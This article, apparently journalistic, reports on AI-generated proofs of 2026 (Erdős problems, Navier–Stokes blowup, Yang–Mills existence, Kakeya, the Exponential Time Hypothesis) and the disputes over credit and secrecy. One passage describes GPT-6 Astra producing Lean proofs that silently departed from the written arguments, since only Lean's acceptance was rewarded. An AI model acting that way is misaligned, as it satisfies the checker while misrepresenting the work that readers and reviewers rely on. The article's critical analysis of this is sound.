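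Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if no two different selections from them have the same sum. The powers of two work, and for n = 4 they give 1, 2, 4 and 8. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by using linear algebra to show that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. Bloom then reinterpreted the argument in terms of lattices, which are regular arrangements of points, and found this version more natural.

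These problems were well known, so obscurity cannot explain why they stayed open. The Erdős–Sós proof is the kind of short proof that James Hanson said nobody could rule out, but it is only one example. Specialists will need some time to understand the proof of Problem 571, which Bloom considers the most difficult of the five, and compare it with earlier work.

By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a large set of proofs OpenAI released that month, for which an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů*. AI had therefore solved several of the problems within weeks of Astra's repeated failures on them.

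Solving more problems does not always mean producing more important mathematics. *Left to Solve*, a website where volunteers run their own AI agents on open problems, opened on 26 November and reported 2,616 solutions within days. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the solutions concern an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some are valid proofs of wrongly stated problems.

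### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance conjecture, Problem 90 on Bloom's site, dates from 1946 and proposes an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because each interior point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair contains two points.

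A finer grid gives more pairs at distance 1. If adjacent points are 1/√5 apart, two points are one unit apart when one lies 1 step across and 2 steps up from the other, since 1² + 2² = 5. Counting all directions, each interior point has eight partners at distance 1, which gives about 4n pairs. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16 partners, because 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², and a spacing of 1/√1105 gives 32.

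One can find such numbers with the Gaussian integers, which have the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes can be factored in this system:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i).

Multiplying a complex factor of 5 by a complex factor of 13 gives a way to write 65 as a sum of two squares. For instance, (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i gives 4² + 7², and (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i gives 8² + 1². Including another prime of this kind, such as 17 or 29, doubles the number of ways.

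But the available primes keep getting larger, and the grid has to grow to contain the necessary distances, so each doubling requires a larger increase in the number of points than the last. The result is about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The best upper bound, proved in 1984, is a constant times n^(4/3) pairs, which did not rule out a better arrangement.

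On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had found such an arrangement. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, called algebraic number fields, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length one. It showed that suitable fields exist by using infinite class field towers, endless chains of number fields each built from the previous one by a standard rule. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for distances in the plane. The proof gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

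The new bound exceeds the number of pairs from a suitable square grid only when n is vastly larger than a million. With a million points, n^1.014 is about 1.2 million, while the grid gives more than 20 million pairs.

OpenAI states that the proof came from testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. People chose the collection, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper with a simpler version. OpenAI later measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. But OpenAI did not report in its announcement how many other problems in the collection the model failed to solve, so readers cannot calculate the model's success rate from it.

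Specialists judged this result very differently from the answers in the Gemini study. Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist, wrote that he believed every combinatorial geometer had thought about the problem. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most prestigious journals. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought it showed that AI models can have original and ingenious ideas. Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

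Bloom was more cautious. He agreed, with some qualification, that the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, because it showed that number theory was much more useful for such questions than they had suspected. He expected AI to have similar successes by finding unexpected connections and pushing existing methods to their limits.

Bloom and three colleagues soon applied related techniques to a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you form all the sums and all the products of pairs from a set of numbers, at least one of these two collections must be nearly as large as possible. They found sets of real numbers for which both collections are smaller than the conjecture allows, though the original question about whole numbers remains open.

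## The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It was far more expensive than GPT-6 Astra's solutions to five Erdős problems, which cost between $47 and $1,384 each. The proof addresses one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. If it holds up to further scrutiny, it is by far the most important proof an AI model had produced by then, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

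### What the problem asks

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid and treat it as a continuous substance, without following individual molecules. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∆u + f and ∇ · u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. On the right are the pressure, the friction between neighbouring parcels and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed.

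The term (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, so fast motion can produce still faster motion. Viscosity counters this by smoothing out differences in speed. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions always exist in a generalised sense, but he left open whether a smooth flow stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so a singularity would mean the equations no longer described the fluid.

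Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official statement of the problem, which can be solved by proving any one of four claims. Under claims A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under claims C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down in those two settings.

OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. The main theorem of its paper *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* states that, for every positive viscosity, there is a smooth force, limited in time and space, that drives the speed of a fluid initially at rest to infinity while its total kinetic energy stays bounded. The theorem does not settle A or B because it does not cover fluids with no external force.

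### A collapsing vortex and a smooth force

Finding some force f that produces a singularity is easy, because one can put any flow into the equation and define f as whatever makes the two sides balance. The hard part is choosing a flow whose speed becomes infinite while f stays smooth, because several terms in the equation then grow without limit and have to cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI's flow is a vortex around a vertical axis. Fluid spirals in towards the axis and leaves along it, moving up or down away from a dividing layer near the middle. The fluid spins faster as it moves inwards, like a skater pulling in her arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin back out, but the inflow replaces it.

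If τ is the time left before the singularity and h is a fixed number between 0 and 1/100, the radius of the vortex core shrinks in proportion to τ^(1/2) and its height in proportion to τ^(1/2 − h), while its highest speeds grow in proportion to τ^(−1/2 − h). For example, if h = 0.005 and the time left falls by a factor of 10,000, the radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the height by a factor of about 95, so the core becomes slightly more slender. The highest speeds rise by a factor of about 105. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, and the volume shrinks so much that the core's energy falls by a factor of about 87, which is why the speed can become infinite without infinite energy.

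The core and the calmer flow far from the axis both nearly satisfy the equations without any force. But they do not fit together in the ring-shaped region where they meet, and the force needed to hold the flow in shape there would become infinite. OpenAI's construction therefore adds brief ripples, called pulses, whose motion carries the missing momentum from place to place.

The pulses can do this even though their velocities average to zero around the ring. Suppose that half the fluid moves outwards at speed 1 and circles the axis 1 unit faster than average, while the other half moves inwards at speed 1 and circles 1 unit slower than average. The transport of spin depends on the outward velocity multiplied by the difference in circling speed. This product is 1 × 1 in the first half and (−1) × (−1) in the second, so both halves carry spin outwards.

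A very weak outside force starts each pulse. The pulse grows by taking energy from the difference in speed between neighbouring layers of fluid, until its wavelength becomes so short that viscosity damps it. The pulses occur on finer and finer scales as the singularity approaches, and further corrections remove the remaining errors.

### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company found the proof. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few other important ones. Many agents running the model worked at the same time, and they could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages within their groups. Some groups received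 versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem, and others received C and D.

The researchers also gave the agents some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and proved that an Euler flow can develop a singularity without any outside force. This result led the researchers to decide that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler proof as a starting point.

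Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful insights, then wrote new prompts to share them with other groups. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof received prompts of this kind and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

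| | Navier–Stokes | All problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents | 2.7 million | 4.9 million |
| Output tokens | about 130 billion | about 300 billion |
| Estimated cost at public prices | $6–10 million | $15–20 million |

That is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens for each of the 10,000 agents. If all of them had run for the full 88 hours, their combined work would equal about a century of one agent running nonstop. The cost estimates come from NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), which applied OpenAI's prices for its best public model. The programmer Simon Willison used the same method and calculated a total of $15 million. The true cost of running the internal model is unknown, though Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says OpenAI executives told reporters that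 the solution had cost "millions of dollars". The lowest of these estimates is 20,000 times the limit of $300 per problem for each model in the FrontierMath Erdős test.

The run is an impressive example of what many AI agents can do in a few days, but it is hard to tell how much their number mattered. The model was also new and much stronger than any public one, and OpenAI reports no attempt on Navier–Stokes with fewer agents. The Euler proof took at most about 5,000 agent-hours, less than 1% of the maximum for Navier–Stokes, so a strong model could evidently accomplish a lot with a hundred agents.

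OpenAI's staff chose the problems, recognised what the Euler proof made possible and decided which findings each group should see, but OpenAI says they did not supply the mathematical ideas. Timothy Chow argued in 2025 that machines still could not draw up large-scale plans of attack, and in this run people still did part of that planning.

### How far people had prepared the ground

The mathematician Diego Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the Navier–Stokes equations had a singularity. Opinion began to change in 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo simulated fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions and found a likely singularity in the Euler equations. But the cylinder's wall helped cause that singularity, and the Millennium problem concerns fluid without walls.

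In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Luis Martínez-Zoroa, a student of Córdoba's, introduced a different method that did not rely on computers. In Tao's (2026) explanation, one starts with a smooth flow and adds a small correction that varies rapidly within a tiny region. The existing flow amplifies the correction exponentially, while the correction barely affects the flow. Once the correction dominates, one adds another on a still smaller scale, and so on without end. According to *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026), the fluid equation then reduces to an endless list of much simpler equations for the position, distortion and growth of each correction, or layer. Each layer depends only on the ones before it. The outside force creates the layers and absorbs the small errors in the approximation.

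By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used layers to prove that a version of the Euler equations develops singularities, but the force they used was not smooth. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one, and the Millennium problem requires the total force to be smooth.

Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, took up the method with the help of several companies' AI models. Buckmaster wrote that they made slow progress for most of a year. But by 22 August 2026 they had a proof, verified in Lean, that the Euler equations with a smooth force can develop a singularity. They announced it, along with similar results for two related fluid equations, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They also had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes.

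People had therefore found a promising direction, built a method for it and, with AI help, solved the corresponding problem without viscosity. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medalist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

It is less clear how much OpenAI's proof owes to them. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while OpenAI had solved the Euler problem by quite different means. Laín-Sanclemente, who works with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, lists OpenAI among those who have used layers. But OpenAI's manuscript cites 16 works, none of which is by either of the two mathematicians.

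The pulses resemble layers in that a weak force starts them, a larger flow amplifies them, and they appear on ever smaller scales. But in the layer method, the singularity forms because each layer overtakes the last. In OpenAI's flow, the core of the vortex collapses, keeping nearly the same shape relative to its shrinking scales, and the pulses keep the force smooth. Laín-Sanclemente treats flows of nearly constant shape as a separate approach that many others had already used. OpenAI's proof thus appears to combine features of two known approaches. That combination may well count as an insight, as the use of number theory did for the unit distance conjecture, but the agents had earlier work to build on.

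### The dispute over priority and data

Buckmaster and Alpöge had used Codex during their project and put unpublished drafts into it. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing of their progress and adopted the method they were using. Diario TI's *OpenAI anuncia la resolución del problema de Navier-Stokes mediante IA* (2026) reports that in his first public statement he stressed that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and was not accusing anyone. Two weeks later he told NPR that a good deal of indirect evidence suggested OpenAI had known much more about the pair's work than it admitted, though only its AI agents, and not any person, might have had this knowledge. He also said that OpenAI had offered to put him on its paper if he dropped Alpöge, who works for a competitor.

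OpenAI confirms that rumours prompted its effort, but says it realised only later that they concerned Alpöge and Buckmaster. It says that after verifying its own proof, it contacted the pair to offer a simultaneous release and recognise their priority, because it believed they had also solved Navier–Stokes. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and says nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

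*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that there is no proof that the private drafts helped to train the model. Outsiders cannot rule this out either, because they cannot inspect the training data. The agents could also have used Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's method, which was published, since they could read a stored copy of the internet. The rumour was useful too, because it suggested that AI tools could now solve problems of this kind. AlphaEvolve, for comparison, improved sharply on Nikodym sets after researchers told it only how good a solution was possible. OpenAI does not state whether the rumour it heard on 1 September named the Navier–Stokes problem.

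### What the Lean files verify

OpenAI published the Lean files with the 166-page paper. Javier Gómez-Serrano told NPR that the files compile as expected and that mathematicians seem to agree the theorem is correct. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 9 September. According to Diario TI, its rules require a solution to appear in a recognised publication, remain in print for at least two years and win general acceptance. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

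The Lean files do not show that the written paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that their arguments sometimes differ. As an example, they gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The written proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the wrong ones in the written proof.

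The first example in OpenAI's paper is an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma solves an equation by splitting a function F into waves and dividing the size of each wave by a number that may be very small. The solution is therefore less smooth than F. According to the paper, bounds on m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to bound m derivatives of the solution, but the Lean version requires m + 5. The difference comes from how each proof adds up the waves. After accounting for the other factors, the paper sums terms of size 1/(1 + |k|)³, where k is the frequency, while the Lean proof uses a fourth power. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, but the fourth power requires one more derivative of F.

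The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions with the same force must be identical. The Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different bound, which depends on how fast the velocity varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

None of this refutes the theorem. Reed (2026), in *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*, presents the first discrepancy as an error in the proof, but Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written argument is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Lean accepted the final result with the weaker estimate, so the result does not depend on the stronger one. OpenAI describes its files as formalisations of the paper's "results", which is a weaker claim than saying they translate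 every step.

The mismatch arose because the AI system had to produce a proof of the theorem that Lean would accept, but nothing rewarded it for keeping to the written argument. It could therefore replace any written step that was wrong or awkward to formalise. Like AlphaEvolve's scorers, Lean checked only what people had specified. This matters most for readers who want to learn from the paper or use its intermediate results, since the Lean files do not verify them. Bastounis and colleagues want such papers to go through the same peer review as any other proof. AI can help with that review. When they described their concerns to GPT-6 Astra, it located each discrepancy in less than four minutes, though they still had to check both texts by hand.

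### What mathematicians learned from the proof

James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Gómez-Serrano, who had worked with AlphaEvolve and does not generally object to AI in mathematics, said that the paper was "not written for humans". He complained that it does not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones or show how the ideas connect. He thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that mathematicians could not yet learn much from it.

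Buckmaster called it terribly written, but he also described one of the papers he had released with Alpöge as "AI slop" and apologised for it. He said they had planned to spend longer making the machine-written proofs readable, but competition with OpenAI forced them to publish early. In both cases, the proof was verified before anyone could explain it well.

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement on 11 September that criticised "misaligned goals" between AI companies and the mathematical community. Maynard, who signed it, said the episode could have been a wonderful demonstration of collaboration between people and AI but had become a "scrappy, messy battle". OpenAI responded later that month by setting up an independent advisory group of mathematicians to help review and explain new results. Hairer, another signatory, joined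 the group, which has no say in how fast OpenAI pursues new mathematics.

These complaints date from the first two weeks, and specialists have since had more time. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites OpenAI's manuscript and constructs self-similar flows, the same kind as the vortex core. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) deals with the pulses. The older human method has also kept producing results. In October and November, Laín-Sanclemente published notes from seminars he gave at four universities on his work with Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The three used layers to settle an open question about two-dimensional fluids whose density varies. The notes explain the purpose of each step, which Gómez-Serrano found lacking in OpenAI's paper.

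### The case without an outside force

On 20 November, the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes. They claim that a singularity can form with no outside force. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that many mathematicians regard the unforced case as the real problem. When there is a force, one may suspect that the singularity depends partly on how the force was designed, even if the force is smooth.

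Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also calls the new result stronger than OpenAI's. It is logically stronger because zero counts as a smooth force, so a singularity without a force would, depending on the setting, prove claim C or D and also disprove A or B, which OpenAI's theorem leaves open.

But the evidence for it is weaker so far. The proof depends on a numerical calculation, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the certificate for that calculation when Faisal reported on the paper on 21 November. Other mathematicians can read the 79-page paper but cannot confirm the result until they can check the calculation.

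## Yang–Mills existence and the October 2026 release of proofs

On 26 October 2026, seven weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI claimed progress on another Millennium Prize Problem. This one concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving it requires proving that the theory exists, meaning that a consistent mathematical object fits the physicists' description, and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI's result concerns only existence.

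### Existence and the mass gap

Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the first Yang–Mills theory in 1954. It resembles electromagnetism, except that the fields that carry the force also act on one another. Mint reports that the theory's predictions agree extremely well with experiments, but mathematicians want a construction without approximations.

A common approach starts from a simplified version of the theory that certainly exists, in which a grid of points inside a box replaces space and time. With ten points along each of the four dimensions, the grid has 10,000 points, and every prediction is an ordinary, though enormous, integral. Halving the spacing raises the number of points to 160,000. To reach the full theory, one has to show that the predictions approach definite values as the spacing shrinks to zero and the box grows to fill all of space and time.

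The limit must also satisfy the axioms that mathematicians require of any quantum field theory, and it must be the right theory. A commenter on Peter Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) explains that such a limit could turn out to be a complicated construction of a free theory, in which particles never affect each other.

In a theory with a mass gap, every state except empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy. Electromagnetism on its own has no such minimum, because photons have no mass and can have arbitrarily little energy. According to Mint, a proof of the mass gap might help explain why quarks bind into protons and neutrons.

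### What the five physicists confirmed

According to OpenAI's dates, which Woit quotes, its models produced a written proof of existence on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. The Lean version, about a million lines long, took another 37 days, until 16 October, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes. The written manuscript has 1,147 pages, some of which cover two related theories that include matter.

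OpenAI gave this material to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing it: David Gross (the chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 3 November that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean files matched the standard ones. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the model had proved existence, and published the Lean files. They held back the manuscript, which they "do not claim to fully understand". They had confirmed what the theorem states and relied on Lean to verify the proof.

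In a statement on 25 November, Douglas and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it describes is Yang–Mills theory. They devised stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction is based.

A formal statement in this field can easily be too weak. Reservoir's independent project *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* includes a draft statement of the Yang–Mills problem, and its maintainers warn that a two-dimensional toy model can satisfy the existence part. Specialists also had little experience of formalising such theories. In *Formalization of QFT*, offered in March as a proof of concept, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) had proved in Lean only that a free theory exists in four dimensions and satisfies a standard set of axioms.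 A theorem stating merely that some theory satisfies those axioms would have added nothing to their result.

Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the result does not even settle the existence half. The official description of the problem, by Jaffe and the physicist Edward Witten, excludes proofs that rely on compactness alone. For a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1, compactness guarantees only that some selection of the terms approaches a limit. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … has no limit as a whole, and selecting the 0s gives a different limit from selecting the 1s. Similarly, a compactness argument can show that some sequence of growing boxes leads to a limiting theory, but it does not show whether another sequence would lead to the same one, and it gives little information about the limit.

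Jaffe and Witten allow compactness if other techniques establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms. Woit says OpenAI has proved neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* also reports that, according to the proof paper itself, the proof does not show that the infinite-volume limit is unique. But Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, sat on the committee that accepted the result. Woit does not dispute that Lean accepted the proof. The disagreement is about whether the theorem is strong enough to count as half of the prize problem.

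### Would ten Balabans have been enough?

The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematician at Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. Roughly, Balaban averaged the fields over small blocks of the grid, then over larger blocks, and controlled the errors precisely at every stage. Witten told Mint that this programme had no obvious fatal obstacles but was very complicated. He believes that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s".

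If Witten is right, existence remained open mainly because too few people were able and willing to do a huge amount of difficult work. A company that can run thousands of agents could do that work without a new idea. Witten thinks the mass gap is different, because the model could draw on Balaban's work to prove existence, but no such starting point exists for the mass gap. He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is "pretty far off". According to Head Topics, Vishnu Jejjala, a physicist at the University of the Witwatersrand, similarly thinks the existence proof shows that language models can carry out long, technically demanding arguments when the theory is known, a strategy exists and a computer can check every line.

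Other facts fit this reading. Jaffe and Witten wrote in their description of the problem that there was "ample indication" that known methods could be extended to construct the theory in a finite box whose opposite sides are joined. Another team was also close. Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had posted a manuscript of about a thousand pages on the three-dimensional theory and said they had an existence proof in four dimensions, though it filled tens of thousands of unchecked pages. After OpenAI's manuscript became public, Woit wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw "little in the way of the new ideas" that the subject needs.

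But the task also required letting the box grow to infinite size, and Jaffe and Witten wrote that existing methods did not suggest how to do this. One commenter on Woit's post thought this was the main reason Balaban gave up. So the known approach, at least as they described it, was not enough to prove the theorem OpenAI claims. If the model completed the proof with a compactness argument, as Woit says, the case fits Witten's account well, but the result is weaker than the one Jaffe and Witten asked for. If specialists find that the proof controls the limit in a stronger way, it probably contains an idea that Balaban's programme lacked.

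Witten's remark is also an expert's judgement about something that never happened. He made it before the manuscript was public and after a machine had finished the proof, when it is easier to believe that the route was open all along. A programme can have hidden obstacles even when none are obvious. Ten Balabans would also have added more than labour, since Balaban invented the techniques as well as carrying them out. They might have found a shortcut, and then the decisive contribution would again have been insight.

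His comparison yields a prediction. If a model soon proved the mass gap, that would be strong evidence against the idea that machines succeed only where people have already worked out an approach. Witten offered his guess "at the risk of possibly sounding foolish".

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. They contain solutions to, or partial progress on, 372 problems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. If those problems were counted in the same way as the roughly 4,000 that the model attempted, it solved or made partial progress on about 9% of them, a much higher rate than Aletheia's, which found new answers to four of 700 Erdős problems. But the two sets of problems differ, and the 9% includes partial progress, which is a looser standard than a solution.

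About 45% of the manuscripts, or some 325, came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. By 12 November, three papers in OpenAI's release had been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version. Three retractions among roughly 400 unformalised papers is very few, but this counts only the errors people have found, and it would also be low if hardly anyone had read the papers closely.

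The Lean versions are stronger evidence, but Xena notes that nobody had systematically run the tests needed before trusting code written by an AI system. So in mid-November most of the collection was still a set of claims, some far better supported than others. A reader who needs one of these theorems has to check its paper and Lean statement individually.

### Kakeya sets and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

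The other two results of 26 October concern well-known conjectures in geometry and computer science. The Kakeya conjecture grew out of asking how small an area a needle can sweep out while turning to point in every direction. AlphaEvolve worked on a finite version of the problem, but this result concerns ordinary continuous space. A set that contains a needle of length 1 in every direction can have zero area, or zero volume in higher dimensions, but the conjecture is that it must still be large in another sense.

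That sense is dimension, which you can measure by covering a set with small boxes. If the boxes are 1/100 wide, a line segment of length 1 needs about 100 of them and a solid square needs about 10,000. With boxes a tenth as wide, the segment needs ten times as many and the square a hundred times as many. According to the conjecture, as the boxes shrink, the number needed to cover a Kakeya set in n dimensions grows almost as fast as the number for a solid n-dimensional cube. Mathematicians had already proved this for up to three dimensions.

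OpenAI claims a proof in every dimension, as a consequence of a theorem about waves. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that the model's manuscript proves the local smoothing conjecture, which would also settle a third conjecture, Stein's restriction conjecture. A wave can focus sharply at one instant, like light passing through a lens. Local smoothing means that the wave is less concentrated when averaged over a period of time. This is connected to needles because a wave can be built from narrow beams travelling in different directions, each following a thin tube. If a Kakeya set were too small, the tubes could overlap so heavily that the wave stayed more concentrated than local smoothing allows.

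The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi helped propose in 1999, implies that every method of solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. 3-SAT is a version of the problem that SAT solvers work on, with at most three variables in each condition. Trying every choice of true or false for n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts. Much faster methods exist, but every method known before OpenAI's announcement still took exponential time in the worst case. A method that took 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis. For 100 variables, 2^√n is 1,024, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

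In its paper, OpenAI presents an algorithm that it claims takes subexponential time. The algorithm even counts all the satisfying choices instead of just deciding whether one exists. The result would not settle whether P equals NP, because the algorithm still takes longer than any polynomial in n. But hundreds of papers assumed the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard, and those arguments would lose their basis.

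Tests on examples cannot establish a claim about the worst case for every n, so OpenAI's claim depends on its proof. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean confirmed a slightly weaker running-time bound than the paper's, but one that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Bastounis and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof. At the end of October, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT were organising an independent review.

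If the review supports the paper, this result will be harder than the Yang–Mills proof to explain as work along a known route, because most experts believed the hypothesis and had little reason to look for such an algorithm. But Williams had already refuted some variants of the hypothesis, so the model may have had more to build on than this suggests. The Kakeya proof was at an earlier stage, with the manuscript publicly released by OpenAI and experts beginning to work out what it contained.

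### Complaints about secrecy and OpenAI's answer

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, many mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October thought that AI companies were flooding the field with nearly impenetrable papers while hiding the details of important results. They warned that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and can create an illusion of progress. Kevin Buzzard said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

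OpenAI had tried to address earlier complaints in its announcement of 26 October. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts must turn into understanding. The company asked outside researchers, whom it called shepherds, to organise this work, and followed their advice on how to release each result. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?* reports that the researchers are unpaid, sign no confidentiality agreements and speak only for themselves. OpenAI does not seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and it leaves the groups to identify the earlier work they drew on. It also gave $5 million to the Simons Foundation for workshops and other programmes to study AI results.

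OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians, set up in September, objected to this plan. It recommended that companies stop choosing particular people to see results first, because this gives unequal access, biases the selection and lets companies benefit from the experts' reputations. It wanted companies to publish results in scientific repositories with Lean proofs, explain how they chose the problems and pay experts to analyse the output. It also called for the immediate release of the Yang–Mills material.

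The physicists relented on 25 November and published everything they still had, marking each item as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues defended the delay by noting that they had found the weak formal theorem and the missing credits before most other people could see the proof. They compared the delay to the few days a preprint server holds papers for moderation. But they accepted that a group should not set such a policy for itself, and said they would not delay further releases while physicists discussed the question.

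The comparison with a preprint server leaves out that OpenAI had already publicised the result. For a month, outsiders could read the claim but not the manuscript, and for the first two weeks they could not see the Lean files either. The delay mattered most for the broadest claims in the announcement, which were existence proofs for quantum chromodynamics (the theory of quarks and the strong force) and for "a unified completion of the Standard Model" (the accepted theory of known particles). The committee's assessments of both were still very incomplete on 25 November. Once he could read the second construction, Woit objected that it has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses.

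## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

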